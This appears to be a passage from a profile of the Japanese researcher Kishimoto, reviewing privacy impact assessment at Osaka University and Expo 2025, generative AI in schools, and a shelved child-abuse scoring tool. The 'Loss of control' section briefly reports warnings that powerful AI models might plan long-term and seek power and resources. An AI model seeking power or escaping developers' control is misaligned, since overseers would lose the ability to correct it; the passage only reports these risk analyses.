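Osaka University (2025) announced in April 2025 that it was extending face recognition to gates and lending machines at all four of its libraries. ELSI NOTE 43 had called for a separate threshold analysis of each new function. The earlier assessment would not cover the new data flows, because Panasonic Connect, not NEC, supplied the recognition technology. The annual report does not mention a check of the library system.

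### Privacy impact assessment

The center based its method on privacy impact assessment (PIA), a review of possible harms to privacy and ways to reduce them, done before an organization uses personal data. Several Western countries introduced PIA in the 1990s, mostly for public bodies. In 2018 the European Union made a version of it compulsory for high-risk data processing, including by companies. In 2021 Japan's data protection commission said it would encourage companies to adopt PIA.

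There is no standard way to score risks. According to Tsujimura and colleagues, American and Australian assessors compare a project with a list of principles, while others use a matrix, which has three levels on each side in Britain and five in New Zealand. The Japanese commission's example matrix has four levels on each side, like the center's.

PIA appeals to Kishimoto partly because he thinks consent protects people poorly. In an earlier survey by him and his colleagues, about 70% of respondents who did not work in data businesses said they did not check privacy policies. In slides from January 2026, Kishimoto argued that companies use consent to shift responsibility for safety onto users and make them lie about having read the policy. Even a careful reader can't tell what will happen once AI combines the data with other data.

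He also sees two weaknesses in PIA. A thorough report can be as long and difficult as the privacy policy it is meant to improve on. The report also usually covers only harms, although people will accept some risk for a large benefit and have no reason to accept even a small risk for no benefit.

### Adding value at Expo 2025

The 2025 World Expo in Osaka gave him a chance to address both weaknesses. He joined the organizers' expert panel on data use, which first met in March 2022, and later described its work in ELSI NOTE 65 (Kishimoto (2025), in *大阪・関西万博における責任あるデータ利活用の試みとしての“VPIA”*). The panel considered calling its method "Value Impact Assessment", but members worried that the name would seem to hide the risks, so they settled on Value and Privacy Impact Assessment (VPIA).

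The panel also adopted five principles, whose initials spell TRUST.

| Principle | Main way of applying it |
|---|---|
| Transparency & Privacy | Service providers assessed their own risks, and the organizers published summaries |
| Resilience & Security | Providers followed common security guidelines |
| User Controllability & Accountability | Visitors chose whether to share data, on a screen linked to the assessments |
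| Sustainability, Equity, Inclusivity | Reviewers came from varied backgrounds |
| Together for Co-Creation | Providers shared data through a common catalog |

In July 2022 Osaka University's Expo committee hosted a workshop where 13 students discussed how the Expo should use data. Some wanted to see who had judged a data use to be safe. Others said they would trust a review more if people like themselves took part. Others would gladly share data if they could see a benefit. The final design closely matched these wishes.

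A provider first completed a screening checklist adapted from one used by London's transport authority. If a full assessment was necessary, the provider described the benefits to individuals and society, the data it would collect, the risks and countermeasures, and the residual risk, and confirmed that it was obeying the law. The organizers checked that the report was complete. Five outside reviewers, known as the VPIA Community, then read it from the viewpoints of users, ELSI, young people, international visitors and data sharing.

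Each reviewer answered six questions about whether the benefits, data handling and risks were understandable. The organizers published the five reviewers' answers separately, and visitors could open them through a balance-scale icon on the consent screen. A visitor could therefore see the opinion of a reviewer in a similar position without reading the whole report.

The reviewers rated how well a reader could understand a provider's report, not whether the service was safe. An earlier plan had them rate the provider's efforts as especially good, sufficient or incomplete, but the organizers changed the scale in July 2023. Kishimoto explains that the reviewers represented ordinary users and were not there to give a seal of approval. That is a realistic role for five lay readers, but a provider could describe a bad practice clearly and still receive the best rating. The provider still decided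 whether the residual risk was acceptable.

### What the Expo reviews covered and changed

More than 30 systems shared data at the Expo, and ten services came under VPIA. Eight had full assessments:

- ticket entry by face recognition
- payment by face recognition
- Personal Agent, an AI guide that suggested routes
- a virtual version of the Expo
- a travel guide
- a rewards program
- a digital stamp rally
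- an app for one of the pavilions

The other two, the ticket website and the system that managed visitors' Expo IDs, had only partial assessments, which left out the steps on data flows and risks and the outside review. This is a notable gap because many of the other services used the registration data in the ID system.

Most of the documented changes were to the reports. Providers could rewrite passages that a reviewer had not understood and resubmit them, sometimes more than once. Kishimoto and his co-authors on a conference paper believe the process also made providers more careful about privacy, but he names no service that a provider redesigned or withdrew because of it.

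Visitors made about 2.8 million consent settings, and the organizers recorded no notable incident. Kishimoto counts this as a major achievement of the Expo's data policy. This is weaker evidence about VPIA itself, since he does not report how many visitors read an assessment before deciding. Those who read one sent more than 1,000 comments in the first month. Many found the explanations clear and persuasive, while others found them too long, a fault of PIA that the panel had hoped to correct.

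In August 2025 the organizers' staff looked back at the eight full assessments and found that the providers had judged benefits poorly. The Personal Agent report had left out the data's usefulness for analyzing crowds and revising evening tickets. The assessment of face payment had not covered the difficulty shop staff would have operating it. In the rewards program, each member gained less as more people joined. Reviewers suggested repeating the assessment about every two months, and the staff thought that some low-risk services had not needed a full one.

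The Expo's general privacy policy had also caused alarm. Kishimoto's January 2026 slides list that reaction among the public complaints the Expo had faced, but neither the slides nor ELSI NOTE 65 explains what people objected to or whether the organizers changed the policy. VPIA examined one service at a time, so it could not replace a review of the whole policy.

Kishimoto discussed public hostility to the Expo more fully in ELSI NOTE 64 (November 2025). He treated the event like a new technology, with the organizers' rules as law, media and online opinion as society, and the Expo's theme as the ethics that should connect them. Critics attacked projects such as a "200-million-yen toilet", and the architects had to defend their work on social media. He argued that the organizers' loose control let such disputes spread, but also left room for fan art and unofficial maps, which helped visitors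 feel that the Expo was theirs. VPIA was a more formal attempt to close the same gap between providers and the public. Providers explained themselves, and reviewers represented the public.

### Who checked the assessors?

ELSI NOTE 43 describes the center's position as similar to that of a third party. The center was separate from the office that ran the entry system, but both belonged to the university, which had already announced the project. The center had also developed its method with NEC, whose product it was assessing, and their joint research continued until March 2025.

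The second author, Takanori Tanaka, was an NEC employee on secondment to the center. The report discloses this on its first page and adds that he took part on the center's behalf and had no direct connection with the NEC department supplying the university. It also describes the joint research, so readers can take these ties into account. Nothing in the report suggests that the ties softened the scores, but a finding that the system was unacceptable would have embarrassed both the assessors' employer and their research partner.

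Some of the same people and companies were involved at the Expo. NEC (2024) announced that it would supply face recognition for payments and entry, the two face-recognition services that later went through VPIA. One of the five reviewers, Amelia Katirai, had co-written ELSI NOTE 43 before moving to the University of Tsukuba, and another had a position at Osaka University. Kishimoto helped design VPIA and then wrote its history. He acknowledged his role on the panel, and in ELSI NOTE 64 he described himself as a fan who had visited the Expo 42 times. There is no known independent evaluation of the campus assessment or VPIA.

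## What has he argued about generative AI and AI in public services?

The campus doors and the Expo services each had an operator who could assess the risks before people used them. But people were using generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request, before Kishimoto's center could assess its risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an anonymous poll soon afterwards, 17% of 4,497 Stanford students said they had used it for that autumn's coursework or exams. Kishimoto and two colleagues, Amelia Katirai and Kazuki Ide, responded with two overviews of the issues generative AI raises.

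### The overviews of 2023

Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023) published *An overview of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI)* of generative AI on 12 April 2023 as ELSI NOTE 26. It covers events up to the end of March, and they warned that things might look quite different a week later.

They started from three questions researchers already asked about AI: whether the developers collected and processed the training data properly, whether the algorithm is accurate and fair, and whether the outputs and uses are acceptable. Generative AI raised further problems. Because a model learns from what people have already made, it treats anything nobody has digitized as if it did not exist. One model can also serve many purposes, so researchers have to examine its effects in each part of society.

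The authors discussed image and text generators separately but sorted the issues under the same seven headings: data, copyright, bias, privacy and security, the information environment, the natural environment, and risks from advanced AI systems. They then described reactions in seven fields, including education, journalism, the courts and medicine.

They discussed Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data and outputs were both disputed. Its developers used 5.85 billion captioned images that a German nonprofit, LAION, had gathered from the web. Artists objected that the model could imitate their styles. Critics also spoke of "data laundering", in which a research body collects copyrighted work for research and a company then builds a commercial product on it. Katirai and colleagues also cited an opposing view from two American legal scholars, Lemley and Casey, who had argued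 in 2021 that developers should be free to train on copyrighted material because broad access to data makes systems safer and fairer. Japan had revised its copyright law in 2018 to allow the use of works for data analysis.

Some of the harms in the overview had little to do with bad data or wrong answers. After a shooting at Michigan State University, staff at Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to write a message to their own students, and said so in the message. The university apologized for its lack of empathy.

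The overview mainly collects other people's findings, and the authors seldom weighed one issue against another. They reported, for example, that Bender and colleagues considered environmental impact the top priority for large language models, but gave no ranking of their own. That is understandable in a document written so quickly, but it leaves a company or ministry with a long list and little idea of where to start.

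### Loss of control

None of the seven headings is devoted to catastrophic risk or to people losing control of AI. Under "risks from advanced AI systems", the authors asked whether a single private company should control such an influential technology, since OpenAI had withheld details of how it built GPT-4. They also cited the American senator Chris Murphy, who had mistakenly written that ChatGPT taught itself advanced chemistry, as an example of how people can misunderstand AI when nobody explains how it works.

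They did report other people's warnings about loss of control. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed twelve risks, including that powerful models might make long-term plans and seek power and resources, and that competition might lower safety standards. They also described the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned that even the developers could not reliably understand, predict or control their systems.

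Kishimoto's later risk matrix would not have filled this gap, because a score based on the share of people affected cannot represent a small chance of harm to everyone.

### Governments and AI companies

The first overview ended with governments' early responses. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a recent data leak, the apparent lack of a legal basis for collecting so much training data, and the absence of any age check. The British government preferred flexible rules that would encourage innovation.

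Policy became the main subject of the second overview, ELSI NOTE 30, which Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide (2023) published on 5 September as *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI*. It covers policy around the world from April to August 2023. At 67 pages, it is almost twice as long as the first.

Japan later chose light regulation. Parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025 to encourage innovation while dealing with risks. According to the government's summary, officials can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice. The law has no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles effectively places a duty on companies, as One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) explained in its business and human rights newsletter, *グローバルビジネスと人権*. Official guidelines set out most of what companies should do in practice. In July 2026 the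 cabinet promised to review the system constantly.

Kishimoto is not known to have published anything on this law, or on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The law leaves much to the self-assessment he recommends and would need companies to take part willingly. His proposals for getting AI companies to cooperate are clearest in his work on schools.

### When pupils become users

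Before ChatGPT, AI in schools mostly analyzed pupils. Shiga University's *EdTech ELSI101* (2022), a booklet from a project Kishimoto took part in, describes software that measures pupils' ability, chooses exercises for them, or uses their faces and voices to judge whether they are concentrating or confused.

In *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an English-language paper on Japanese education, Kishimoto argued that generative AI turns pupils into active users, which increases both the possible benefits and the risks. He followed the technology from the collection of training data to the output, and identified bias, false answers, privacy violations and copyright infringement as the main problems. Its use in schools also raises the question of what teaching, learning and schools are for.

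He proposed that schools and education authorities influence AI companies through procurement guidelines, which set conditions for buying a product, and through pledges from the companies. He argued that institutions also need their own policies, and that teachers and pupils need training in how to use AI. He wanted these measures to protect the trust on which education depends.

A case from Los Angeles shows why the conditions of purchase matter. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto (2025) described it in *生成AIの教育への導入のELSI（倫理的・法的・社会的課題）を考えるための国内外ケース集* (ELSI NOTE 57), a collection of cases from Japan and abroad. The company AllHere had built a chatbot called "Ed" that used school records to answer parents' questions, such as what their child's mathematics mark was. A former AllHere engineer told the school district that the chatbot's instructions to the AI model contained pupils' personal data, some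 of it irrelevant to the question. He said this broke the district's security policy. If he was right, the district had suitable rules and the supplier did not follow them, so someone would have to check the product even if there were procurement guidelines.

The need for school policies is clearest when teachers suspect cheating. In 2023 the AI detector Turnitin wrongly flagged an essay by a final-year student at the University of California. The university started a disciplinary process before she heard of the accusation, and she had to gather the evidence herself. Her file's editing history cleared her, but the investigation stayed on record and she had to report it when applying to law school. In a study by Liang and colleagues that the authors cite, AI detectors wrongly flagged 61% of texts by non-native English speakers and 5% of those by native speakers.

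Schools sometimes win these disputes. Parents in Massachusetts sued after a high school punished their son for using AI in a history assignment, arguing that the student handbook did not forbid it. The school replied that the handbook banned unauthorized technology, and a federal court upheld the punishment in November 2024. A clearer policy might have prevented the lawsuit, but the case does not show that the school treated the pupil unfairly.

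Designing the product well may achieve more than training pupils. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto reported an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, who gave high school pupils tutors based on GPT-4. Pupils with unrestricted access did better while practicing, but in an exam without the tutor they did worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this loss, though its users did no better in the exam than pupils without a tutor.

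Wakabayashi and Kishimoto concluded that nobody can stop generative AI from entering schools, and that its arrival may also do good. They hoped it would lead people to rediscover the parts of education that AI could replace but should not, though they did not say which parts. An example in their collection suggests that authorities can still refuse particular uses. In 2024, the Australian state of Victoria barred teachers from using generative AI to write school reports.

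The Japanese government has also accepted generative AI in schools, with conditions. In the preface to its guidelines, the education ministry (MEXT, 2026) recognizes that the technology is useful but raises concerns ranging from bias and security to the meaning of learning.

### A tool for judging child abuse

The stakes are higher when officials use AI to help decide whether a child is safe at home. In Japan, child guidance centers can take a child they believe is at risk into temporary custody, in principle for up to two months. The centers, which are short of staff, did so in 29,860 abuse cases in fiscal 2022.

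To help them, the government spent about 1 billion yen on an AI tool, and the Children and Families Agency had a near-complete prototype by early 2024. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) examined the project in *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (ELSI NOTE 60), a review of press coverage of two such tools. The developers trained the agency's tool on about 5,000 abuse records. A caseworker would enter 91 items, such as whether the child was injured and how the parents behaved, and the tool would return scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the risk of further abuse.

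Child guidance centers under ten local governments then tried it on 100 past cases, and their senior staff judged the custody scores.

| Senior staff's view of the custody score | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Too high | 13 |
| Too low | 41 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No such doubt | 38 |

The design explains some of the poor results. Staff could enter whether a child had an injury but not how severe it was, and the list left out important signs such as weight loss. Outside experts said that the items gave too little information for a score, but that a longer list would take staff too long to complete.

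The agency postponed the release. It judged that few centers would use the tool, and that the scores could lead staff to make wrong decisions when a child's life might be at stake. It had published this conclusion in December 2024, but the decision became widely known only when the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported it in March 2025. The agency still planned to train a later tool on written case notes, and it obtained money for AI software to transcribe and summarize interviews and phone calls.

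In its headline, the *Yomiuri* reported mistakes in 60% of cases, and the regulatory news service MLex referred to "high error rates" in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*. Both claims are stronger than the test supports, because the senior staff compared the scores with their own impressions rather than with what later happened to the children. The 62% is therefore the rate at which staff disagreed with the scores. But experienced staff thought 41 scores were too low, which was a good reason to stop because a low score could leave a child in danger.

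Other commentators were harsher about the project as a whole. Sakamaki (2025) called it a "fiasco" in the title of an MLex commentary. People on social media complained that the money could have paid for children's meals. The computer scientist Ichiro Sato said the agency should have studied whether the idea was feasible before starting. Kishimoto and Kudo noted in the agency's defense that the 1 billion yen was spread over several years and that design work began in 2021, before language models that could handle written notes were in wide use.

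### The 39% score in Mie

The *Yomiuri* report reminded many readers of an earlier case in Mie Prefecture, where a four-year-old girl died in May 2023 and police arrested her mother. The press reported that an AI tool had given the girl a "protection rate" of 39%. Many people concluded that officials had left her at home because they trusted the tool.

Kishimoto and Kudo showed that events happened in a different order. In February 2022 the girl's nursery reported suspected abuse. Staff at the child guidance center decided not to take her into custody, because her bruises were slight and her mother seemed willing to accept guidance. They ran the tool the next day, and it returned 39%. The center was then unable to meet the family, so nobody updated the figure in the fifteen months before she died.

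The press reported the number correctly but misrepresented its role. The authors argued that AI became a scapegoat, which drew attention away from the decisions people had made. They suggested that the coverage may have fed a "moral panic", an excessive reaction to a perceived threat, because it combined AI with the death of a child.

The prefecture's review committee barely mentioned AI in its March 2024 report. It found that staff had hardly used the tool's analysis, and recommended that they use such tools more. It also wrote that the result was not normally available until the next day. AiCAN, which supplies the tool, replied that its system is designed to show results immediately.

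According to this account, the tool did not cause the decision, but that does not show that it would have helped. The 39% was the share of similar past cases in which officials had taken children into custody, not the probability that this girl was being abused. The head of the center later said that the figure had matched the staff's impression, so seeing it a day earlier might only have made them more confident.

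Such a score also reflects the limits of past practice. Kishimoto and Kudo pointed out that centers often lack room to take in a high-risk child. Mie's two shelters had a total of 35 places. If officials left children at home for lack of space, those cases would lower the protection rate for similar children later.

### Planning how to stop

Kishimoto and Kudo concluded that public bodies spend too much time on whether to develop or use AI and too little on when and how to give it up, a subject they called the "ELSI of withdrawal". They argued that before a project begins, officials should set criteria for continuing or stopping it, and that if it fails, they should explain what went wrong. They thought this especially necessary in Japan, where government bodies assume that they do not make mistakes and ending a project can damage an official's career.

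The agency did roughly what the authors recommend when it tested the tool, published the poor result and stopped before any center had to rely on it. But it had already built most of a prototype by then, and it might have found the problem sooner and at lower cost if it had set criteria at the start.

Kishimoto and Kudo also questioned the government's priorities. In 2019, ministers had called for faster development of AI to judge urgent cases. In a December 2020 survey, over 90% of the responding centers said they did not analyze or use their own case data. Kishimoto and Kudo suggested that improving these basic systems first might have led to better use of AI. The survey came from AiCAN, which sells software to such centers and so had an interest in the result.

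They did not propose a threshold for stopping. Choosing one would require comparing the tool with how staff decide now, which is by filling in a risk assessment sheet of about six pages. The same survey found that only about a tenth of the centers using such sheets took steps to keep their staff's ratings consistent. Senior staff doubted 62 of the tool's 100 scores, but nobody knows how many they would have doubted if their colleagues had filled in the sheets.
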